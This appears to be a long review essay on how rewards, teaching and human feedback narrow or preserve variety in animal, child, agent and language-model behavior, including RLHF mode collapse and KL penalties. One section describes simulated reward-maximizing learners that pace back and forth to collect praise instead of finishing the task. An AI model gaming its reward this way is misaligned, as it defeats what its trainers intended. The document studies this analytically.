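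A simpler possibility is that poor rewards weaken responding, and weak responding is more variable. Stahlman and Blaisdell found that slower pecking went with more variable timing, so this could explain their timing results, but how fast the birds pecked did not predict how widely pecks spread across the screen. They also consider whether behavior that earns little is more easily disrupted by small changes in the bird or its surroundings. That would produce variety without any search for alternatives, and these experiments don't rule it out.

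The search explanation also has to cover cases where searching cannot help. Stahlman and Blaisdell cite work from their laboratory in which food followed a signal regardless of what the pigeon did. Pecking was still more variable after signals that were less likely to be followed by food. The birds may have been applying a tendency that is useful elsewhere, but varying their pecks did not earn them food in this experiment.

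In 2004, Neuringer wrote that infrequent reward had small and inconsistent effects on variety, and that what a trainer rewarded mattered more than how often. Stahlman and Blaisdell think newer evidence has made this view outdated. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the animals in the newer experiments did not have to vary. Rats that must vary to earn food can become less varied when food is scarce, as the previous section described. Some of the older inconsistency could also come from the range of reward frequencies that researchers tested. These pigeons would have shown no difference between 100% and 12.5% reward, although rats behaved differently at 100% and 25%.

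### Missing rewards as a signal

An animal may also learn what a missing reward means. In the experiment by Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002), missed rewards were the rats' only clue that the rule had changed. These missed rewards led to more variety after one rule change and more repetition after the other. A missed reward can therefore prompt a learner to repeat itself if repetition was rewarded in similar circumstances before.

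These rats could learn little from one missed reward, because the experimenters left some correct repetitions unrewarded so that both rules produced rewards equally often. The uncertainty is greater when rewards are rarer. If a response has always produced food, a single miss shows that something has changed. If it produces food 12.5% of the time, an animal must go 23 trials without food before the chance of such a run occurring by luck falls below 5%. At 4.4%, it takes 67 trials. Animals do persist longer in extinction if their responses were previously rewarded only some of the time. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, interpret this persistence as a useful adaptation to places where food is scarce.

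People may face the same uncertainty. Kinloch, Foster and McEwan (2009), in *Extinction-Induced Variability in Human Behavior*, gave 11 people points for pressing a space bar if they had waited long enough since their last press. When the points stopped, all 11 varied their timing more than they had at the end of training. Those who had trained on several waiting times became more variable than those who had trained on one. However, some people who had trained on one waiting time had earned points for only 1% to 3% of their presses, so they may hardly have noticed that the points had stopped.

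An explicit error signal removes much of this uncertainty by marking a failure that the learner might otherwise put down to chance, so it should make the learner change course sooner. It is less clear whether it also makes the learner try a wider range of alternatives. Galizio and colleagues flashed a light for 1.5 seconds after every unrewarded sequence, including during extinction, and their pigeons' behavior eventually became less varied. But they had no comparison group that lost food without the flashes, so the effect of the light is unknown.

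A signal of success can also keep people's behavior varied. In an experiment by Maes (2003), which Kinloch and colleagues review, people saw the word "correct" when they pressed three keys in a sufficiently varied order. Their sequences became less varied when the word stopped appearing. Maes suggested that rats vary more in extinction because they no longer have rewarded sequences to repeat, while people do not have this habit of repetition. People may instead have learned from the word that varying was the aim, and lost sight of that aim when the word disappeared.

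Punishment may work differently from a missing reward or a neutral error signal, because a painful event produces its own reactions. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock will freeze when it hears the tone, and it doesn't try alternatives while frozen. A threat can also suppress good behavior along with bad. Anselme and Güntürkün describe guppies that feed on mosquito larvae near the water's surface. When an artificial bird of prey passed overhead, the fish moved to deeper water and stayed away from the feeding place until the danger was gone.

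The shock and the bird did not depend on what the animal had just done, so neither example cleanly tests punishment. To test how punishment affects variety, an experimenter would need to penalize one response, leave several others safe, and compare the result with ending the reward for that response. If the animal kept using the safe responses, the penalty would have removed an error without reducing acceptable diversity. If it stopped responding or settled on one safe response, the penalty would have suppressed good alternatives too.

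### When the animal stops responding

Extinction is a poor way to keep an animal's behavior varied for long, because the animal eventually stops responding. The extra variety may last for hours or for a few sessions. Leising and colleagues point out that the drop in responding also limits how much data researchers can collect without retraining the animal, which is one reason many now study rare rewards instead. A language model has to answer every prompt, so the animal results don't show what it will do when every attempt fails.

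The new behavior need not be useful, either. In complete extinction, no response earns food, so an animal can try every alternative without finding a better one. The pigeons that pecked more widely across the touchscreen got no more food, and their long pauses only delayed the end of the trial. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that trying alternatives helps animals in the wild, where another place or method may still yield food. An experimenter who wants extinction to produce useful variety would need to reward at least one alternative.

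A response that disappears in extinction can return after a rest. In a classic experiment, dogs that had stopped salivating to the sound of a metronome started again after a break of minutes or hours. Rats have shown this recovery even after more than a hundred rounds of extinction. A test at the end of extinction can therefore underestimate how many behaviors an animal can still produce. A trainer may also wrongly conclude from such a test that an unwanted habit is gone.

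## People teaching children and virtual agents

In most of the experiments described so far, equipment delivered rewards by a fixed rule. When feedback comes from a person, the learner can also consider why the person gave it and what they left out. The learner's conclusions can narrow their behavior even if the person never discourages anything.

### What a helpful teacher leaves out

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 preschoolers at a science museum. The researchers built a toy from colored pipes with four functions that were hard to spot. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes contained a mirror.

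An experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways:

- She told the "taught" children that she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled out the tube to make the squeak.
- She gave the "interrupted" children the same lesson, but broke off right after it, saying she had forgotten to write something down.
- With the "accident" group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had set off the squeak by chance.
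- She showed the last group the toy without demonstrating anything.

She then invited every child to play and see if they could figure out how the toy worked.

| | Taught | Interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of play time spent on the squeak | 68% | 53% | 38% | n/a |

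The taught children explored least. They also stopped playing soonest, but they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so shorter play doesn't explain the difference. This was a loss of acceptable diversity, since the other functions worked and the experimenter had encouraged the children to explore. The reward of hearing the squeak can't explain the difference either, because the "accident" group could make the same squeak.

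Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result as a reasonable inference. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything worth knowing, so if she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. They express this with Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the toy, d is what the adult demonstrated, and P(d | h) depends on why the child thinks the adult demonstrated it. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to squeak only, or to squeak and light up. A helpful teacher will show only the squeak if the toy does nothing else, but might also show only the squeak one time in ten if the toy lights up too. After a lesson that shows only the squeak, the child should be 91% sure that the toy does nothing else. An accidental squeak is equally likely with either toy, so it should leave the child at 50%.

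The interrupted children fit this account less well, because they had little reason to think the lesson was complete but still spent more than half their time on the squeak. The main statistical test compared the taught children with the average of the other three groups, so it doesn't show that an interruption is enough to restore exploration.

A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the lesson had to be aimed at the child. Children who overheard the experimenter teach another child tried 3.9 kinds of action, only slightly more than the 3.1 tried by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teach their own parent tried 5.3. The researchers think children assume that other children know about as much as they do, so a lesson that is complete for another child is complete for them too, while a lesson for an adult may leave things out. They could not entirely rule out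 that children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although children in both groups were equally likely to learn how to make the squeak.

A behavior analyst could explain the results without assuming that children reason about teachers. If adults have often praised children for copying a lesson, a lesson may work like the key colors that signaled to Page and Neuringer's pigeons when to repeat and when to vary. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a trainer can't predict from the rewards alone how much a child will explore.

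The narrowing also does less harm when the teacher's lesson is complete. If the experimenter had shown all four functions, the children would have had little left to find. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers who know only part of a subject could let learners investigate first and instruct them afterward.

### Endorsing a child's own discovery

These lessons were more like a reference answer than feedback on something the child had done. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) studied both, using a similar toy with 148 preschoolers in Hungary. An adult either demonstrated one of the toy's four functions or let the child play until they found one. The adult then either said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" or made a remark that gave no information about the toy. A baseline group only played with the toy.

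| How the child learned of the function | Adult's remark | Kinds of action tried | Share of play time on that function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated it | Endorsed it | 4.4 | 52% |
| Child found it | Endorsed it | 5.8 | 53% |
| Adult demonstrated it | Uninformative | 6.2 | 29% |
| Child found it | Uninformative | 6.1 | 43% |

The endorsement made children spend more time on the endorsed function whether it followed a teacher's demonstration or the child's own discovery, but it clearly reduced exploration only after a demonstration. One possible reason is that a teacher who praises a child's discovery hasn't chosen what to show, so the child has less reason to think there is nothing else to find.

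The evidence that endorsing a discovery leaves exploration intact is weak. Children who heard their discovery endorsed tried 0.8 fewer kinds of action than the baseline group, after adjustment for age (95% confidence interval from 2.3 fewer to 0.7 more). The researchers also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function by themselves, so those groups may have contained keener explorers. However, they replaced some passive children in the other groups too.

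A teacher's wording can also affect how closely children copy a method. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* cites work by Clegg and Legare in which children learning a task were more likely to copy its unnecessary steps after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it." The word "we" makes the method sound like a rule rather than one person's habit. A teacher who wants pupils to keep looking for other methods may therefore need to say so.

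### Rewards as messages

Adults seem to expect learners to read intentions into rewards and punishments. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. The dogs moved on a three-by-three grid. The path went up two tiles from the bottom left corner and then right two tiles to the house, and the garden covered the other four tiles. After each step, the trainer chose a response between an electric shock (−1) and treats (+1).

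Most trainers praised correct steps along the way. A dog that takes praise as a sign that a step was right will learn the path, but one that tries to collect as much praise as possible may do better by going back and repeating steps. Suppose each correct step on the path earns 0.5, a step back earns nothing, and entering the house earns 1 and ends the day. A dog that walks straight home collects 2.5. If it has ten steps a day, it can step back and forward again three times on the way and collect 4. With no limit on steps, a dog that values later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones would keep repeating steps and never go home.

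Punishing wrong steps doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to go in loops. A dog can go up twice and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. A trainer who marks each step as right or wrong will reward four of these six steps, including the one that leaves the garden, and punish two. In the first experiment, trainers' responses to this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave feedback that made at least one loop rewarding overall. When a longer loop mixed rewards with punishments, the researchers counted it only if the trainer had judged that a dog would prefer that mixture to nothing.

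In three later experiments, with 180 trainers each, the dogs (or, in one case, a virtual child) were programs that learned from the feedback. Some inferred which behavior the trainer had in mind, and people trained these successfully. Others maximized reward, and these learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. Trainers did not reduce the rewards that these programs were exploiting. People had less success training the programs that were better at maximizing reward. In simulations, the reward maximizers could learn the task from a trainer who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong turns.

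The loops narrow the dog's behavior in a way the trainer never intended. A trainer may think a pacing dog is stuck in a habit and needs more encouragement, even though the encouragement keeps it pacing. We can learn less from the experiments about the loss of good alternatives, because the grid had only one direct route that avoided the garden.

Trainers differed in how much freedom their feedback allowed. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. This teaches a learner which places are allowed, so it leaves more options open, but it also lets the learner get more reward by pacing back and forth.

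Human learners may well interpret feedback in the way these trainers expected. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates a message. Ho and colleagues also describe research by Meyer in which learners took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, when they believed the teacher already knew their ability. A pupil praised for an easy answer may conclude that the teacher expects little of them.

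### Praise that depends on past behavior

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) found that people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. Online volunteers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They did not know that the researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. For two rounds, the dog either walked straight across the green tiles ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the detour. Volunteers rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared their ratings of the first step of the third round.

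The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two ratings did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the first. Fatigue can't explain why volunteers praised a step from one dog and punished the same step from another, though it could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

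The researchers propose that human feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage as the gain from an action relative to the average action in that situation.

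To see what this predicts for the dogs, suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6, and the shortest safe route 10.

| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of the detour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the green tiles | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| The detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| The shortest safe route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The sign of the feedback matches the advantage function for the bad and good dogs, but not for the alright dog, which did what it always did and so should have received a neutral rating. Volunteers may have been punishing it for failing to improve or for falling short of the instructions. The experiment shows that trainers take past behavior into account, but not that their feedback follows the advantage function closely.

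If feedback roughly follows the advantage, praise will taper off as the agent improves. Suppose an agent takes the shortest safe route with probability p and otherwise crosses the green tiles. The safe route is worth 10 and the agent's usual behavior is worth 10p, so the route's advantage is 10(1 − p). That is 9 when the agent takes the route one time in ten, 1 when it takes it nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does.

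Tapering praise could help preserve good alternatives. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), in which praise makes the action just taken more likely and the alternatives less likely. Suppose an agent no longer makes errors and uses two routes equally often, each worth 10. If the trainer keeps praising every success, each trip strengthens one good route at the expense of the other. These changes cancel out on average, but a chance run of trips on one route can leave the agent using it almost exclusively. If praise instead matches the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior, both routes earn 0 and the agent keeps using both. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test a case like this, so this is a prediction from the mathematics.

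Real trainers may not taper their praise enough for this to happen. Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog scripted to improve and then perform perfectly for seven days. For correct steps before the final one, rewards fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 over the experiment, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the dog was still getting substantial praise for a task it had mastered.

A COACH agent doesn't change without feedback, so when a trainer's praise fades to nothing, the agent keeps whatever mixture of behaviors it had at that point. Animals in extinction instead become more variable and then stop responding.

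Fading praise can still make a learner drop a good behavior if its algorithm treats praise as a measure of an action's value, as the earlier algorithm TAMER does. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward. Because this was weaker than the earlier bursts, it lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it.

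COACH learned five behaviors on the same robot, each in under two minutes. But the trainer was one of the researchers, so people who don't know how the algorithm works might have less success.

### Variety the trainer can't see

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep COACH, a version of COACH that learns from raw images in the video game Minecraft. The agent always takes the action that its policy makes most probable, because random choices could produce a confusing mixture of actions and leave the trainer unsure what to praise or correct. The original COACH also always took the most probable action.

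This makes the agent look less varied than its policy is. The Minecraft agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. If the probabilities of these actions in some situation are 36%, 33% and 31%, the U-value of the policy is almost 1, but the U-value of the behavior is 0 because the agent moves forward every time. Even if turning left would be just as good, the trainer doesn't see it and can't praise it.

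Deep COACH also has an entropy term, which pushes the action probabilities closer together and so counteracts the narrowing effect of praise. Arumugam and colleagues included it mainly to make the agent respond quickly to feedback. One or two corrections can change which action is most likely when the probabilities are nearly equal, but if one action has a probability of 98%, the trainer may have to repeat a correction many times before seeing any effect, and may give up.

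Arumugam and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they tried the original COACH in Minecraft. The agent sometimes became "locked" into repeating a single action, and feedback could not change it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the original's simpler network, so the missing entropy term may not have been responsible. The original also lacked Deep COACH's memory of past feedback.

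An entropy term raises the probability of any neglected action, whether that action is a good alternative or a mistake. It therefore maintains total diversity, and the trainer's feedback has to separate the acceptable actions from the rest. When the agent was learning to walk to a gold block, most of that feedback was early corrections, with relatively little praise. Two of the researchers trained the agent, which learned each of its two tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals.

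It is unclear how much random behavior confuses trainers. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, the dogs took a random step 20% of the time, and in another they never did. People rewarded and punished in much the same way in both, and had the same difficulty with dogs that maximized reward. In two other experiments, trainers' daily ratings of a scripted dog's ability closely followed its true chance of taking a correct step, even though it made some random mistakes as it improved. However, the dogs moved on a nine-tile grid, which is much easier to follow than Minecraft.

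## Language models trained on human preference ratings

The people who rate a language model's answers see even less of its range than the trainers of the Minecraft agent did. In RLHF, a rater typically compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to build a predictor called a reward model. It scores each answer separately, so a repeated joke gets the same score each time. Like the yoked pigeons, the language model gets rewards that don't depend on variety. It may therefore settle on a few answers even if the raters would have been happy with many others.

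### Imitation compared with ratings

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to make a language model summarize Reddit posts. All three started from LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

- Imitation: the model learned to reproduce existing summaries, from a collection of about 120,000 posts.
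- RLHF: the researchers trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, then trained the imitation model to score well on it.
- Best of 16: the imitation model wrote 16 summaries and the reward model picked one. This uses the raters' preferences without changing the language model.

The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. To assess diversity, they counted distinct short word sequences, measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, and checked how often sentences contradicted rather than implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less diverse than the imitation model's on the first two measures. The third showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because summaries of the same post rarely contradict each other.

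Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts to see whether the model wrote similarly whatever it was summarizing. RLHF slightly reduced this kind of diversity. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries did not reduce it on the first two measures. The raters' preferences therefore don't fully explain the greater uniformity, and training on the reward model's scores probably contributed.

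GPT-4, standing in for human judges, also rated the RLHF model's summaries above the imitation model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, a type of text the models had not trained on. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been bad summaries. The study measured total diversity, so it doesn't show how much variety among acceptable summaries the model lost.

The evidence also comes mainly from one task. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, work poorly on long answers.

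### What the training aims for

One cause of narrowing is the goal that developers set. If a model only has to maximize its average score, the best it can do is give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse, and others call it mode collapse. Developers usually counteract it with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of its starting version. The training then maximizes

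J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is a possible answer to a prompt, r(y) is its score, π₀(y) is its probability before training and π(y) is its probability after. The sums run over all possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A short derivation gives the best possible π. Define a distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first formula, and canceling the terms in π₀, leaves

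J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal model therefore gives each answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting probabilities as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to ask whether a perfectly trained model would be diverse. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels and the odds are

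π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When β is 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one over the other by exp(5), or about 148. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the better-scoring one appears more than 99% of the time afterward. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

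Reward models give graded scores, so training on them reduces diversity even among good answers. Two summaries that a rater would find equally acceptable will rarely get the same score, and the difference may only be an error in the reward model. Even when the difference is small, training leads the language model to produce the higher-scoring summary almost always.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the model can't collapse, because every answer with some probability at the start still has some at the end. The model avoids collapse only in a formal sense, since at odds of 10⁴³ to 1, no user would ever see the less likely answer.

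If two answers have exactly the same score, the formula predicts that their odds relative to each other will not change, whatever the strength of the penalty. An ideal model would therefore keep the variety it already had among equally good answers, but it would never make a rare answer as likely as an equally good common one.

Training can reduce diversity more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model for producing either a 1 or a 2. They tried several penalty strengths, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. The formula predicts that the odds will stay where they were, so it doesn't fully explain this result. One possible reason is that a model collects more rewards for an answer it gives more often, so an initial preference can grow. *Expected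 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the rewards using a method called MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation). It adds a bonus to each good answer, just large enough to cancel the answer's lower starting probability, so that the ideal model gives all good answers equally often. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal numbers and still met the task's formatting rules. The model could evidently give both answers, so the problem was in the original rewards.

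The same researchers found a weaker effect on open-ended chat, where a reward model supplied the scores. Ordinary training lowered semantic diversity only from 0.22 to 0.19. MARA did not restore it, but did raise the number of clearly different kinds of answer from about 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6, depending on the version of MARA.

The formula also fails to predict one of Kirk and colleagues' results. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, which in their experiment was the more varied imitation model. But when they strengthened the penalty, the summaries of each post became less diverse. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop well short of that.

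### A penalty for dropping answers

The usual penalty, reverse KL, is large when a model gives answers that its starting version almost never gave, but small when it stops giving answers that its starting version did give. Suppose a model starts with five equally common styles of solution. The penalty for abandoning four of them is β log 5. If β is 0.01, that is only 0.016, on a scale where a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The model would therefore gain by using only one style if that style were correct two percentage points more often than the average.

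Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, built a language model that wrote database queries in five styles, then trained it further with rewards. Afterward, they drew 32 answers to each question and counted the styles. The starting model had used all five, but after training with the usual penalty, most answers were in a single style.

The training rewards depended on whether the query was correct, so raters' tastes can't have caused the narrowing. The rewards could have favored one style if it was slightly more accurate than the others. Still, the model lost ways of writing correct queries even though nobody had discouraged them.

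Li and colleagues also tried forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

This penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving one of the starting model's answers approaches zero, so it strongly discourages dropping a style altogether. The model trained with this penalty kept considerably more of its styles.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength, the differences in reward and the starting probabilities. The two studies may not conflict, because Li and colleagues changed more than the direction. Their main method applies the forward penalty only to questions that the starting model already answered reliably, and does so by training the model on its own earlier correct answers. Harder questions have no penalty at all. Training on those earlier answers may explain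 much of their result.

### Raters prefer familiar text

The narrowing can also start with the raters. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people rate familiar-feeling text higher even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and of higher quality. A rater could have this bias without knowing it and without wanting answers to be alike.

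Zhang and colleagues represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The starting model's probability for an answer serves as a measure of how typical the text is, because that model learned from a huge amount of human writing. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

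π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and two equally good answers keep their starting odds. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, so the more common answer gains share. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and two equally good answers that started at 2 to 1 end at 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1. The less common answer falls from a third of the output to about 1.5%. If these are the only two acceptable answers, U over acceptable behavior falls from 0.92 to 0.11.

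The penalty strength makes a large difference both to this effect and to that of a small reward gap.

| β | Equal starting odds, reward gap of 0.1 | Starting odds of 2 to 1, equal quality, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 67 million to 1 |

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

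Even when two answers are equally correct, however, the more typical one may be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Four other datasets give weaker support. The preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but these comparisons did not control for correctness. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

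The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For 100-token answers, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, which changes odds of 2 to 1 into 2.1 to 1. The data support the direction of the bias, but not an effect as large as the one in the 64-to-1 example.

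Reward models can also exaggerate raters' habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to small regularities in their training data and concludes that standard RLHF can magnify them. The researchers added training examples in which the answer with the biased feature was worse. This brought the reward models closer to human judgments but reduced their average error by only 6.9%.

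Preference for familiar text can't account for all the narrowing that follows pretraining. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to continue poems. Semantic diversity was 45% before any further training, 21% after imitation and 11% after preference training. Imitation came first and involved no comparisons between answers, yet it removed more diversity in absolute terms. (The next section follows such losses stage by stage in the Olmo 3 models.)

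### Variety that a different prompt brings back

Much of the lost variety seems to remain in the model. After preference training, the diversity of Tulu 3's poems was 11% when Zhang and colleagues asked for one poem at a time, but about 30% when they asked for five poems with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. Their explanation is that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response to each prompt, but the most typical response to a request for a range of poems is itself varied.

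Human raters also noticed the difference when they judged pairs of outputs from several commercial models on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | As a plain list | As a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Stories | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Jokes | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. A model that writes several jokes in one response has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each request is separate.

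These models resemble Page and Neuringer's pigeons, which repeated a sequence when the keys were blue and varied when they were red. A researcher who asked for one joke at a time would conclude that the model knew very few jokes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents a related problem, in which a model may correctly state how often each answer should occur but still give the same answer every time someone asks it to pick one at random. The paper attributes this gap to training for following instructions.

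### One score for people who disagree

Raters also differ from one another, and a reward model usually gives an answer a single score for all of them. The standard way to train it, the Bradley-Terry model, treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model fits this best when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If both answers were equally likely before training, the odds of A over B in the ideal trained model are 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1 and it gives A 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer B would then see it only about 2% of the time, even if everyone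 in the majority thought B was fine.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. Twenty-five people judged each item, either by rating one answer or by choosing between two. They often disagreed about which answer was better.

Reward models predicted human ratings less accurately for answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Part of this gap may be statistical, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart. The comparison doesn't measure how much diversity a language model loses when it is trained with these reward models.

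The study is better known for its claim that different language models give very similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

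Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these figures show. Jiang and colleagues had compared the figures with similarities between pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to unrelated questions, so this comparison makes models look more uniform than they may be. The original study also didn't collect answers from people, who might repeat one another too. In a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

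The original study's best-known example is also less representative than it appears. The study asked its 25 models for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was one of the least diverse topics, and that several other analyses contradicted the two-cluster result. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

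Even if language models do resemble one another, human ratings may not be the cause. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, not the same models before and after RLHF. They suggest that the resemblance may arise because developers use similar data or train on some data generated by other models.

### Several answers in one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a more favorable explanation for the loss of diversity. A trained model may write similar answers because each one now includes points that were previously scattered over several. For example, if five short answers each give a different tip for managing time, one longer answer can give all five. A model that gave the longer answer every time would seem less varied, but the reader would still get every tip.

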